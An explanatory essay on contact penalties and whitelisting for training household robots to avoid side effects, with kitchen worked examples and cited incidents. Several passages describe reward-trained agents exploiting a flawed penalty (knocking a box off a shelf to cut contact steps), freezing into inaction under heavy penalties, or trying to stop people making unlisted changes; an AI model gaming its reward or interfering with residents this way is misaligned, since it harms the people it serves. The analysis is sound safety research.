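# Teaching a household robot to touch only what its task requires: the contact penalty and how it could fail

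## The proposal: reward the task and penalise touching anything it does not need

A contact penalty is a proposed way to train household robots to avoid accidental damage. The robot gains points for finishing its task and loses points whenever it touches an object the task does not require. A robot fetching a mug may touch the mug, but it loses points if it brushes against a vase on the way. The method is attractive because the designer only has to list the few objects the task needs, rather than foresee every accident.

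Homes make this kind of protection hard to engineer. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots that act on camera images and plain-language instructions, cites RT-2, OpenVLA, Mobile ALOHA and several other systems as signs that such robots are becoming feasible for domestic work. It attributes the safety problem more to the homes than to the chores, because homes, unlike factory floors, are not laid out for machines. A movement can look right on camera and still do physical harm. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026), a position paper, calls for robots to keep protecting people, animals and property in situations they have never met, including when they cannot finish the job.

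### A mug, a cereal box and a vase

For example, a resident in a kitchen might ask a robot for the blue mug. The mug is on a shelf behind a cereal box, which the robot must move to reach it. The robot must then carry the mug to the table. The short route is a narrow passage with a vase in it, and a longer route is clear. The resident and a cat are also at home, and both move things around.

A person given this errand would shift the box, take the mug and walk round the vase without thinking about it. A robot that learns from reward will learn to make each of those choices only if it earns more reward than the alternatives.

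### How a robot learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, guided only by a numerical score. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard account for robots, in which time runs in steps. At each step the surroundings are in some state, which here means the positions of the robot, the mug, the box, the vase, the resident and the cat. The robot takes an action, such as turning a wheel or closing its gripper. The surroundings then change to a new state, partly because of the action and partly for other reasons, and the learning system receives a reward, which is a single number.

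The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. In a modern robot it is usually a neural network that works from cameras and other sensors, since the full state is rarely visible. To train the robot, engineers run the policy many times, often in a simulated room, and adjust it to increase the total reward, without ever showing the robot the correct action. A penalty is a negative amount in the reward, so training makes actions that lead to it less likely.

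Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the quantity that training tries to make large is

> r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the start, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward matters. With γ at 1, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. Designers commonly choose a value just below 1.

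Suppose that in the kitchen example, delivering the mug earns a reward of 10, nothing else affects the reward, and γ is 0.99. If the short passage takes 30 steps, the delivery is worth 10 × 0.99³⁰, or about 7.40. If the long way takes 40 steps, it is worth 10 × 0.99⁴⁰, or about 6.69. Training will therefore favour the short passage by a margin of 0.71. The vase is not part of the calculation, so a policy that smashes it scores exactly as well as one that squeezes past.

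### Side effects, and why nobody can list them all

The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which used it to introduce negative side effects. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. More generally, the paper argues, a reward that covers one aspect of a large environment gives the robot no reason to protect the rest, so even a tiny advantage in the task can lead it to cause a large disruption. The 0.71 above is an advantage of this kind.

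A side effect is a change to the surroundings that the task did not require. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, gives two examples in *AI Safety* (2018). If a robot carrying a box breaks a vase, that is a side effect, because the robot could easily have gone around it. If a cooking robot breaks eggs for an omelette, that is not a side effect, because the omelette can't be made without breaking them. Whether breaking something counts as a side effect therefore depends on the task. In the kitchen example, moving the cereal box is part of fetching the mug, but toppling the vase is a side effect.

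The obvious fix, subtracting points for breaking the vase, protects only the vase. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that identifying every possible disruption may not be feasible. In practice, designers tend to add penalties one at a time as they observe bad behaviour. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) called this tedious in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, and it offers no protection against side effects that the designer neither predicted nor noticed. Krakovna and colleagues linked the difficulty to the frame problem, a puzzle from early artificial intelligence about how to specify everything that an action does *not* change.

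Of the general remedies Amodei and colleagues proposed, the impact regulariser is the closest to a contact penalty. It is a term in the reward that penalises any change to the surroundings, so that the robot chooses a way of doing its task that disturbs little. A variant limits the total change the robot may make. They expected this to help on average because people have usually arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them, so an arbitrary change is more likely to make things worse than better.

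The hard part is defining "change". One crude measure is the distance between the room's current state and its starting state, but the result depends on how the designer describes a state. For example, a room with a spinning fan can count as constant or as always changing, depending on the description. Amodei and colleagues also suggested learning the regulariser from many tasks at once, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. For a first experiment, they proposed a toy world with a simple goal, such as moving a block, and vases rearranged at random for every run. The experiment would test whether the robot learned to avoid the vases without being told to.

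### The design

A contact penalty replaces "change", which is hard to define, with "touch", which looks easy to count. The designer writes a permitted list, L, of the objects that the task requires. The reward at each step is then:

> reward = task reward − λ × (number of touched objects not on L)

The penalty weight λ (lambda) is a positive number that sets how much reward the robot loses at each step for each unpermitted object it is touching. If λ is 2 and the robot is touching both the vase and a chair, it loses 4 at that step. If it leans on the vase alone for five steps, it loses 2 at each step. It loses nothing for touching anything on L, however often it does so. The penalty does not depend on the force of the contact or the value of the object.

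For the mug errand, L would contain the mug, the cereal box and the surfaces the robot needs: the floor it drives on, the shelf and the table. Everything else in the kitchen is off the list, including the vase, the cat and the resident.

No single paper seems to have introduced this exact design, and the closest worked-out methods differ in what they penalise. *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (Ni, Ehsani and colleagues, 2021) penalised a robot for how far it moved objects other than its target. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zambelli and colleagues, 2019) penalised excessive impact force. Alex Turner's whitelisting method, described in *Worrying about the Vase*, penalises every change to an object unless that change is on a list of allowed changes.

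### Why list what is needed and not what is forbidden

The designer could instead have listed the objects that the robot must avoid, as some researchers do. In one test in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a robot arm has to carry a block to a goal in a scene that also contains a milk box, a wine bottle and a black book. An instruction such as "avoid the wine bottle" marks one or two of those three objects as obstacles, and the arm is allowed to collide with the rest. This is a sensible way to test whether a system respects an instruction, but as a rule for a home, it would not protect any object that nobody thought to name.

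The permitted list seems to have two advantages over a forbidden list, and the more obvious is that it is shorter. Suppose the kitchen holds two hundred objects, counting the floor and the furniture. The permitted list for the mug errand has five entries. A complete forbidden list would have the other 195, and someone would have to extend it after every shopping trip. A permitted list is usually short because its length depends on the task, and most household errands involve only a handful of things.

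The other advantage of listing what the robot may touch, rather than what it may not, is that omissions are likely to do less harm. If the designer leaves the vase off a forbidden list, the robot can break it without penalty, and the designer may not notice the omission until then. With a permitted list that omits the cereal box, the robot will probably fail to fetch the mug, which is annoying, but the resident can see what went wrong and the designer can add the box. *Worrying about the Vase* makes this claim for whitelisting, where an incomplete list "means missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior." Turner's list contains changes to objects rather than the objects themselves, so the claim applies to a contact penalty only by analogy, though a close one. Computer security has long had a similar rule, which is to refuse access unless someone has explicitly allowed it.

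Krakovna made a broader argument for rules of this kind on the podcast AXRP, where she described work on side effects as a minimal form of the effort to give machines human values. She argued that it is difficult to specify everything people want, but that a general heuristic such as "have little impact" may be easier to capture. A system that follows it could at least avoid catastrophes, even if it does not do quite what people had in mind. When her interviewer pressed her, she said that a useful measure of impact probably has to contain some information about human preferences. A permitted list contains a little of that information, because the person who writes it decides what the task needs.

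### The case for the design

The argument for the contact penalty rests on four premises.

1. Most accidental damage comes through needless contact. The vase falls because the robot's body hits it. Ni and colleagues illustrated the pattern with a simulated robot that carried a pot from the stove to the dining table, as instructed, and pushed a coffee maker and a toaster off the counter on its way.

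2. The designer can list the objects that a task needs. "Bring me the blue mug" names one of them, and a look at the kitchen supplies the box, the shelf, the table and the floor.

3. Contact is measurable. A physics simulator has to work out which bodies are touching in order to move them realistically, so in simulation the count is there for the taking. A physical robot can carry force sensors in its wrist or a touch-sensitive covering on its arm.

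4. Some value of λ makes the robot avoid everything off the list while still doing the task.

If damage comes from needless contact, a robot that avoids such contact will do little damage. The list separates needless contact from necessary contact, and the sensor or simulator measures the needless contact. With the right λ, the careful route then scores highest.

The invented kitchen numbers show how the fourth premise is supposed to work. Suppose the robot that takes the short passage touches the vase for a single step, halfway through its 30-step trip. Discounting reduces the penalty to 0.99¹⁵ × λ, or about 0.86λ, so the short passage is now worth 7.40 − 0.86λ. The long way is still worth 6.69, because the robot touches nothing off the list. The long way is therefore worth more whenever λ is greater than about 0.82. In theory λ has no upper limit, and at either 1 or 1,000 the best policy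 is to move the box, take the mug and go round the vase.

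## What counts as contact, and what damage contact leaves out

The kitchen arithmetic relies on the first and third premises of the case for the design, that a low count of needless touches means little damage and that someone can count those touches. Both premises depend on what the designer means by contact. The penalty could include at least four quantities: whether the robot touches an object, how hard it presses, how far the object moves, and what condition the object ends up in.

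### Four quantities a designer could count

The simplest measure of contact records only whether the robot is touching something at each step, so a light brush counts the same as a hard blow. Simulators already track this. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe-training methods, uses a cost signal of this kind whenever a restricted limb touches the ground. A physical robot needs touch-sensitive skin over every part that might hit something, or it must infer contact from unexpected loads on its joints.

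Huang, Zambelli and colleagues penalised the force of contact, which distinguishes a light brush from a hard blow. A simulator can calculate this force, though the result depends on how stiff the simulated objects are, and a physical robot can measure it with wrist sensors or sensitive skin. According to *No Need to Look!* (2025), which describes a robot arm covered in such skin, engineers have typically used the skin to detect collisions and keep impact forces within prescribed limits, for example by stopping the robot. But a push that would not hurt a person can still topple a vase.

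Ni and colleagues penalised the distance an object moves. A simulator stores every object's position, but a robot in a home has to estimate positions from its cameras and will miss whatever they can't see. Distance also doesn't measure what happened to the object. In *Worrying about the Vase*, Turner listed total displacement as a flawed measure of impact, partly because it treats breaking a vase and preventing the break as equally bad.

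Condition means the state of an object, such as whether a vase is upright and whole or a hob is off. A simulator can only supply the conditions built into it, and a simulated vase is often a rigid block that cannot break. A home robot needs cameras and software that can tell an intact vase from a cracked one. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) uses a simple measure of condition. In its simulated tests, a robot has to move its gripper across a table of unknown objects without tipping any of them too far, since a toppled object might spill its contents. The cost for each object depends on how far it tips and how close the robot is to it, and the highest cost determines how safe the situation is.

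Four invented incidents show how much the measures differ. None of the objects is on the permitted list. A newton is roughly the weight of a small apple.

| Incident | Steps in contact | Peak force | Distance moved | Condition afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's elbow brushes the vase | 1 | 2 newtons | 0 cm | intact |
| Its elbow tips the vase over | 1 | 3 newtons | 40 cm | smashed |
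| Its base slides a chair aside | 40 | 15 newtons | 60 cm | intact |
| Its elbow strikes a glass cabinet door | 1 | 80 newtons | 0 cm | cracked |

Ignoring discounting, the contact penalty defined earlier is 40λ for sliding the chair and λ for smashing the vase. A penalty based on force or distance would also be larger for the chair than for the vase, and one based on distance would be zero for the cracked door. Only a penalty based on the objects' condition would separate the harmless incidents from the harmful ones.

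An object's condition, however, is a poor training signal on its own, because it changes only once the damage is done. A robot might brush against vases dozens of times in training before breaking one, whereas a touch penalty would discourage it from the first brush, so it makes sense to combine measures. Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom*, a documentation page for a widely used set of simulated safety tasks, describes vases with separate costs for contact, for displacement beyond a threshold and for velocity. In one of the tasks, only the contact and velocity costs are on by default, so a vase the robot has shoved aside adds no further cost once it comes to rest.

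### Touch without harm

The robot touches the floor at every step of every errand, so the permitted list for the mug errand includes the floor. If it didn't, the penalty would favour the shorter route. Suppose the run ends when the robot delivers the mug. With discounting, the penalty for floor contact would be 26.03λ over the 30 steps of the short passage and 33.10λ over the 40 steps of the long way. The long way would therefore add 7.07λ in floor penalties, while avoiding only 0.86λ for touching the vase. The short passage already led by 0.71 without any penalty, so it would now lead by 0.71 + 6.21λ. No positive λ could make the robot go round the vase, and raising λ would only increase the short passage's lead.

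As noted earlier, an incomplete permitted list mostly leads to unfinished errands. But if the list omits an object that the robot touches constantly, the penalty grows the longer the robot takes, so the robot has a reason to rush.

Other harmless touches in the kitchen are briefer, such as when the robot's fingers graze the table as it sets down the mug. It may also have to press a light switch to see the shelf. A penalty based on distance also needs a rule about when to measure. If the robot moves the cereal box 30 cm aside and later puts it back, the box has travelled 60 cm but ends up where it started. A penalty on the distance travelled would penalize the robot for putting the box back, whereas a penalty on the final distance from the starting point would not.

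Some robots also use touch to find things. The arm in *No Need to Look!* makes a rough scan with its skin, locates the object more precisely with the end of the arm, and moves into position to grasp it. A penalty on all contact would discourage the robot from searching this way. *TACTIC* (2026), which uses touch and vision to control contact along a robot's whole arm, also treats contact as something to manage. It cites earlier work on "beneficial and acceptable contact" in robotic assistance and on limiting force while reaching through clutter. For a shelf packed with cereal boxes, a limit on force may well be more practical than a ban on touching.

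### Where working robots draw the line

Engineers who train legged robots already have to separate acceptable from unacceptable contact, because these robots must touch the ground to walk. Huang, Huang and Hou (2026), in *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to use stairs so that robots like it could search burning buildings. Their reward subtracts 8.0 when the robot's body, head, hip or thigh touches the ground or an obstacle, but only 0.2 when its calf does, since "mild contact with calf is acceptable." It also slightly penalizes having all four feet off the ground at once.

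The stair-climbing reward distinguishes contacts by the part of the robot involved, whereas the permitted list distinguishes them by the object touched. The reward therefore treats a calf against a step the same as a calf against a vase. The list allows any contact with the floor, so it treats a robot rolling on its wheels the same as one lying on its side. A household robot probably needs to combine both distinctions, so that the gripper may touch the mug and the wheels may touch the floor, but the elbow may touch neither.

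A heavy contact penalty may also have made the robots hesitant on the stairs. On the hardest test level, many of them were reluctant to climb to the top. Huang, Huang and Hou suggested that the robots stayed where they were because falls and collisions were penalized so heavily. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The test steps were up to 14 cm high and the highest in training were 12 cm, so the robots may simply not have learned to climb steps that high.

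For people, the limit should be a distance the robot keeps, not the moment of contact. *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (Lee, Bjelonic and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that made long trips through Zurich and Seville. It could drive or step over stairs, but it had to avoid poles and pedestrians. Its camera tracked people up to 20 metres away, and the software added a buffer zone around each of them to the robot's map so that the robot would change course well before contact. When children were in its path, the team stopped it by hand, even though they thought it would most likely have gone round them safely.

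### Harm without touch

Suppose the resident also asks for a glass of water. The tap is now on the permitted list, and the robot opens it, fills the glass and drives off with the water still running. When the sink overflows, the robot has not touched the tap for several minutes, and it only ever touched things it needed. Leaving a hob on after cooking is the same mistake, but more dangerous. Penalties on force or distance moved would not help in either case, because a tap or a knob turns gently and stays where it is. A penalty on changes in an object's condition would help if someone had included "tap running" and "hob on" among the conditions.

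If the robot comes round a corner too fast and the cat bolts, the contact penalty doesn't apply, because the robot has touched nothing. Measuring how far the cat moves would catch this, but it would also count the cat walking to its food bowl. A buffer zone is probably better, and *CRAX* includes similar costs, which grow as a robot moves deeper into a hazardous region.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) gives comparable cases from driving. A self-driving car that does not slow down for puddles can splash pedestrians, and one that keeps swerving to work out its position can startle its own driver. The paper also describes self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls because they were programmed not to run into obstacles. The developers later added the knowledge that a car can edge forward to startle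 the birds and then drive on. A rule against ever frightening animals would be too strict, because it would forbid this solution.

Measuring an object's condition also misses some damage. Turner's whitelisting method measures change by what the robot believes each object to be, so the robot incurs a penalty if a vase becomes a heap of shards. But Turner pointed out in *Worrying about the Vase* that the robot would incur no penalty for passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive. The drive would look the same and the robot would still recognize it as a hard drive, even if the owner's photographs had been erased.

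Turner described two further gaps. His method discounts changes that could be sensor noise, so damage that builds up slowly enough can go unpenalized, as might happen with a damp patch spreading under the sink. The method also has trouble with anything the robot stops watching. If the robot sets off some damage and looks away, it may later mistake the damaged object for a new one and have no sign that the old one changed.

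A robot may see a change clearly without recognizing it as harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues gave the example of a robot that sees the scratch it has made on a wall but doesn't know that the scratch is undesirable. Even with perfect cameras, the penalty would be zero unless someone had told the robot which conditions are bad. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei responded to the common objection that hand-written safety rules miss things. They argued that rules can also be learned from human data, and that a rule such as not striking a person stays useful whatever the task.

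### Three borderline cases

A robot carrying the mug down the short passage could knock the vase over with it. A simulator would record contact between the robot and the mug, and between the mug and the vase, but none between the robot and the vase, so the simplest count would be zero. On a physical robot, skin on the arm would detect nothing, though a force sensor in the wrist would probably register the jolt. The sensible rule is to treat whatever the robot is holding as part of its body. It should also cover objects the robot pushes, because a robot can dirty a rug by pushing a box across it, as Saisubramanian and colleagues noted.

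Now suppose the vase stands on the shelf, and the robot jolts the shelf while reaching for the mug, knocking the vase off. The robot touched only the shelf, which is on the permitted list, and was not holding it. If the rule counted contact through any chain of touching objects, the penalty would apply to nearly everything in the kitchen at every step, because the robot touches the floor and the floor touches nearly everything else. It seems better here to measure whether the vase moved or broke, although the designer must then also decide whether the robot was the cause.

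In the third case, the resident walks backwards into a stationary robot. The sensors register a touch, but they don't show who was at fault, because the force on the robot equals the force on the resident. Penalising such bumps would make no difference to training if they happened equally often whatever the robot did, because every policy would lose the same amount. But the robot can reduce them by staying away from people. Some distance is desirable, but a robot that learns to wait in the utility room until the resident has gone to bed is not much use. The designer could count a touch only when the robot was moving towards the person, but that would excuse a robot that had parked itself across a doorway in the dark as well as the one in this case.

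### A vacuum cleaner that touched only what it was supposed to

Household robots have done damage through contact that their job required. Saisubramanian and colleagues described a robot vacuum in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, spreading the mess around the house. The location seems to be wrong, since a KTVU report from the time, *Dad's post about dog poop, Roomba vacuum goes viral*, identified the owner as Jesse Newton of Arkansas. The report's details come from Newton's own Facebook post. His puppy soiled a living-room rug during the night, and the family's Roomba started its scheduled run at 1:30 a.m. Newton wrote that a Roomba in this situation will coat floorboards, furniture legs, rugs and toy boxes.

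A contact penalty would have done little to prevent this. A vacuum cleaner has to touch floors, rugs and dirt, so all three would be on its permitted list. The robot might have been penalized for touching the furniture and the toy boxes, but not for ruining the rug. The force of contact was also normal. A measure of the rug's condition could have caught the damage, provided the robot could tell a clean rug from a soiled one.

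The manufacturer, iRobot, later responded by improving recognition. It says its j7+ model identifies pet mess and steers around it, according to IFLScience's *Roomba's new design update should help pet owners avoid a pooptastrophe*. In terms of the contact penalty, the new model can remove pet mess from the list of things it is permitted to touch.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also cited a vacuum that caught the hair of a South Korean woman asleep on the floor. The Irish Times' *South Korean woman's hair 'eaten' by robot vacuum cleaner* reported that the machine had apparently mistaken her hair for dust, and that she escaped serious injury after paramedics freed her. Saisubramanian and colleagues called the machine a Roomba, but an update to Crowe's (2015) *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum* says iRobot denied that it was one of its models. The case shows how much the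 penalty depends on recognition. People would not be on a vacuum cleaner's permitted list, so touching her hair should incur a large penalty. But if the system that calculates the penalty also mistakes hair for dust, it will record a permitted touch.

### What is left of the two premises

The first premise, that most accidental damage comes through needless contact, is too broad. It holds well for knocks and collisions, such as an elbow hitting a vase, as long as contact includes touches by objects that the robot carries or pushes. It fails for the overflowing sink and the frightened cat, and for the rug that the vacuum cleaner was supposed to touch. It is unclear how much household damage comes from needless contact. Saisubramanian and colleagues set up a public collection of real side effects, but it draws on news stories, scientific reports and submissions, so it can't show how common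 each kind is.

The third premise, that contact is measurable, is nearly true in a simulator, where touch is easy to read and force and distance are also available. The penalty is needed only while the robot is learning, so a robot trained entirely in simulation could avoid vases at home without touch-sensitive skin, provided it can see the vases and the simulated kitchen was realistic enough. The premise is much weaker for a robot that learns in a real home. Its sensors can register a force on the arm, but it still has to work out what it touched and whether it moved into the object or the object moved into it.

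A more defensible design would use the contact penalty to discourage knocks, limit force where some contact is unavoidable, and add separate penalties for conditions such as a running tap or a hot hob. The designer would then have to list those conditions, which brings back some of the work the contact penalty was supposed to save.

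## The list: which objects, and which changes to them

The second premise in the case for the design is that a designer can list the objects a task needs. Five entries were enough for the mug errand. But listing an object permits every kind of contact with it, so the robot is allowed to crush the cereal box as well as move it aside.

### Four kinds of list

Suppose the resident wants a slice of bread with the mug, so the robot also needs a knife. The designer could write the permissions in at least four ways. The list could name single objects, such as this blue mug, or whole classes, such as mugs. It could pair an object with an action, such as sliding the cereal box. Or it could name a change from one condition to another, such as a whole loaf becoming a sliced one, and leave the method to the robot. Each kind of list permits some things by mistake:

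| Kind of list | Mug | Cereal box | Knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects | dropping it | crushing it | scraping it along the worktop |
| Classes of object | taking a guest's mug | moving a box of eggs | picking up a craft knife |
| Pairs of object and action | carrying it while it is full of hot tea | sliding it off the edge of the shelf | cutting the tablecloth |
| Permitted changes | throwing it to the table, if it lands whole | shoving it hard, if it stays intact | swinging it past the resident's hand on the way to the loaf |

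Pairing objects with actions is not precise enough, because the same action on the same object can be safe or dangerous depending on the object's condition. Wiping a stove burner, for example, is ordinary housework unless the burner is hot. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), a test of household safety, therefore defines each hazard by an action, the classes of object involved and the properties of those objects. Applying its 41 hazards to 181 simulated rooms produced 732,370 combinations of an action and its surroundings. Nobody could write a list that long by hand, so a list that takes account of condition has to consist of general rules.

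Language models can already apply such rules fairly well. On a sample of 1,000 cases, half of them dangerous, the best of nine models was right 92.6% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro caught 99.2% of the dangerous actions but also rejected nearly a quarter of the safe ones. Planning a whole chore was harder: Gemini 3 Pro finished 78% of the chores safely, and no other model reached 65%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. But Farag and colleagues gave the models a written description of every object, while a robot has to detect for itself that a burner is hot.

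The resident mostly cares about how things end up, and a list of permitted changes comes closest to capturing that. The list still has to vary with the task, as Krakovna's omelette example showed. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) uses the same example to argue against absolute rules. If a robot must never make its starting state unreachable, it can't make the omelette, however large the reward. With a penalty instead of a ban, the robot can still make an unlisted change if the reward for the task is large enough.

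### Whitelisting, step by step

Turner's whitelisting method combines a list of permitted changes with a way of measuring them. The following example shows how it works, using invented numbers for the vase in the passage.

1. The agent divides what it observes into objects.
2. For each object, it keeps a probability for every class the object might belong to. For the vase, these might be 0.90 for "vase", 0.06 for "jug" and 0.04 for "shards".
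3. The agent acts, observes again and updates the probabilities. After its elbow hits the vase, they might be 0.10, 0.06 and 0.84.
4. It works out how much probability has moved between classes. Here, 0.80 has moved from "vase" to "shards".
5. It checks each movement against the list. A movement on the list is free, and any other costs reward in proportion to its size.

The reward at each step is then:

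> reward = task reward − λ × (total probability moved by changes not on the list)

If λ is 2 and the list does not include "vase → shards", the agent loses 1.6. When several classes gain and lose probability at once, the designer also needs a rule for matching losses to gains, such as dividing each class's loss among the gaining classes in proportion to their gains.

Probabilities are useful because recognition is never certain. If the agent labelled each object with only its most likely class, a change in the light could switch the label from "vase" to "jug" and trigger the full penalty. With probabilities, a small shift in recognition adds only a small penalty, which Turner's discount for sensor noise reduces further.

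Whitelisting and the contact penalty give different results for several kitchen incidents. Whitelisting doesn't penalize the robot for brushing against the vase, because the vase is still a vase. If the robot jolts the shelf and the vase falls off and breaks, whitelisting penalizes it even though it never touched the vase. But whitelisting doesn't penalize moving objects. In the comments under *Worrying about the Vase*, a reader pointed out that people often drop things where they are hard or impossible to retrieve. For example, a robot might knock the resident's keys behind the fridge. They are still keys, so the penalty is zero. Turner replied that he had not thought of this and was inclined to leave it to the rest of the reward.

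### Why the list has a direction

Each entry on Turner's list permits a change in only one direction. A robot that washes dishes needs the entry "dirty plate → clean plate", which doesn't permit it to make a clean plate dirty. Total displacement, the measure Turner rejected, doesn't distinguish between the two directions. Krakovna, commenting on the post, called direction a very important property because it distinguishes causing an irreversible event from preventing one.

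Permitted changes can also be chained. If the list contains "meal → leftovers" and "leftovers → rubbish", the robot can throw away an untouched dinner in two steps without a penalty, although nobody would have listed "meal → rubbish". Turner considered chaining reasonable because anyone who accepts both steps should accept the result. The dinner seems to be a counterexample, because people accept the two steps expecting someone to eat before the food is thrown away, and the list doesn't include that condition.

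Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that permission to go from a to b and from b to c helps the robot get from a to c only if it can pass through b, which may be much harder than going directly. Turner agreed that the detour might take time or resources.

### Learning the list from examples

Turner proposed showing the agent videos of acceptable changes and adding each change to the list. This saves the designer from writing them all down, but the agent then has to generalise. In Shah's example, permitting the agent to paint any tile any colour requires a separate entry for each change from one colour to another. Five colours need 20 entries, and the videos are unlikely to show them all. The agent could infer that any colour may become any other, but an agent that controls traffic lights should not infer from a permitted change from red to green that it may also switch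 from green to red at any time. Turner conceded that he did not see how to make the agent generalise reasonably here, though he was unsure how much this would matter.

His partial answer was to replace classes with a learned map of objects, in which similar objects lie close together. Each object is a point on the map, and each video adds a pair of points to the list, one for the object before the change and one for the object after. The cost of a new change from z₁ to z₂ is its distance from the nearest example:

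> cost = the smallest value, over all listed examples, of d(z₁, start) + d(z₂, end)

where d is the ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose one video shows a dirty plate becoming clean. A dirty bowl lies near a dirty plate and a clean bowl near a clean plate, perhaps 0.1 away in each case, so washing the bowl costs only 0.2. A vase becoming shards is far from every example and costs much more.

The map needs to reflect the differences people care about, and Turner was not sure it would. A plate with a hairline crack looks almost exactly like an intact one. If the two lie close together on the map, the robot's penalty for cracking a plate while washing it will be only slightly larger than its penalty for washing the plate properly.

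### The test in 100 grid worlds

Turner tested the version with classes in 100 randomly generated grid worlds of at most five squares by five. Two agents earned reward for reaching a goal square as quickly as possible. One used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, and its reward did not depend on the vases. The other also had the whitelisting penalty. To imitate imperfect vision, Turner gave each object's true class a probability of about 0.8 and added varying amounts of random noise.

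In *Worrying about the Vase*, the ordinary learner broke over 80 vases. With a reasonable amount of noise, the whitelisting agent completed every level without side effects. As the noise increased, it failed some levels, up to about 10 of the 100.

This shows that the penalty can work when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show much about kitchens. Turner listed the assumptions and did not claim that they hold in general. The surroundings must divide into distinct objects, and the classes must cover most of the possible harm and stay the same. A small grid world can be designed to meet all three assumptions, and it has no camera or resident.

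The comparison also favored the whitelisting agent because the ordinary learner was not penalized for breaking vases. An agent with a simple penalty for broken vases would probably have done about as well as the whitelisting agent. The main argument for a permitted list is that it protects objects the designer never thought of, and counting broken vases does not test that.

The experiment resembles the toy test that Amodei and colleagues had suggested as a first step towards tests in real environments and, eventually, transfer to completely new applications. Results from richer simulations give some reason for caution. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), agents were penalised for changing the starting state, which is a cruder measure than Turner's. With larger penalties, they tended towards inaction and never completed their goals. When the surroundings also changed at random, the penalty outweighed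 the reward for the task. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later used large random worlds too, but it penalised changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals, so it did not test whitelisting at that scale.

### Lists that are too short or too long

Turner's claim that an incomplete list reduces opportunities but not safety does not hold for the contact penalty. Leaving the cereal box off the list can do more than stop the robot from fetching the mug. Suppose the errand takes 40 steps by the long way, so the delivery is worth 6.69, and the robot starts by clearing the box. It can lift the box aside, which takes five steps of contact, or knock it off the shelf, which takes one.

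| Penalty weight | Lift the box aside | Knock it off the shelf | Leave the mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 1.79 | 5.69 | 0 |
| λ = 2 | −3.11 | 4.69 | 0 |
| λ = 7 | −27.62 | −0.31 | 0 |

At every positive λ, the robot scores higher by knocking the box off than by lifting it, because the penalty counts steps of contact and the box hits the floor after contact has ended. The robot gives up on the mug only when λ is above 6.69. Below that, the omission makes the robot rougher. Whitelisting would handle this case better, since "box of cereal → spilt cereal" is an unlisted change however brief the contact. But Turner's claim has an exception even for whitelisting, because the agent may try to stop other people from making unlisted changes.

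Some evidence that short lists can increase damage comes from robots that plan a path instead of learning from reward. In *IMPACT* (Ling, Owalekar and colleagues, 2025), a simulated robot arm reached for a target object on a crowded table. Four planners tried to touch nothing but the target, the shortest list possible. They succeeded in only 15% to 29% of trials, where success meant reaching the target without prolonged contact and without pushing a fragile object 10 cm or more. Three of the four pushed the fragile objects 6.5 to 7.8 cm on average, compared with 2.5 cm for a planner that could push sturdy objects out of the way. Ling and colleagues explained that the arm could not always follow its planned path and came too close to the obstacles. The fourth planner pushed the fragile objects only 1.9 cm on average, but it reached the target less than a quarter of the time.

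A list that is too long is harder to notice than one that is too short, because a missing entry makes the robot fail an errand, while an unnecessary one goes unnoticed until something breaks. Lists will therefore tend to grow, and an entry such as "boxes", added after the robot had trouble with the cereal, will also let it touch the eggs. In the crowded-table test, listing everything did less harm than listing only the target. When Ling and colleagues set the cost of every object to zero, their best planner still succeeded in 65% of trials, compared with 74% when it took account of which objects were fragile.

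### A pot that the robot may not touch

A missed opportunity can also be a serious harm. Suppose a pot is boiling over as the robot passes the hob on its way to the table, and the hob's knob is not on the list for the mug errand. Turning the knob would incur the penalty λ and earn no reward, so the robot drives past. Putting the knob on the list would remove the penalty, but turning it would still earn no reward.

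Most people would expect a home robot not to leave a lit stove unattended. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) labels it undesirable for a robot helping its owner cook to leave the kitchen for another task while the stove is on. How soon the robot turns off the stove can matter a lot. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a house with a robot, networked devices and hazards that develop on their own. In one task, a pan catches fire 170 seconds after the smoke alarm unless the robot switches off the stove before then. Once the pan is alight, switching off the burner no longer puts out the fire.

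One version of Turner's method ignores changes that would have happened anyway. It guarantees that the agent does no worse than if it had taken no action, but Turner acknowledged that this may still be undesirable. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) likewise calls inaction a problematic standard when its outcome is bad.

The best reply is that the penalty is meant only to limit the damage the robot does. The pot would have boiled over in a house without a robot too. Researchers often treat the two problems separately. *HomeSafeBench* (2025), a test of robots that inspect homes for dangers, distinguishes work on whether robots behave safely from work on using them to protect people from other risks.

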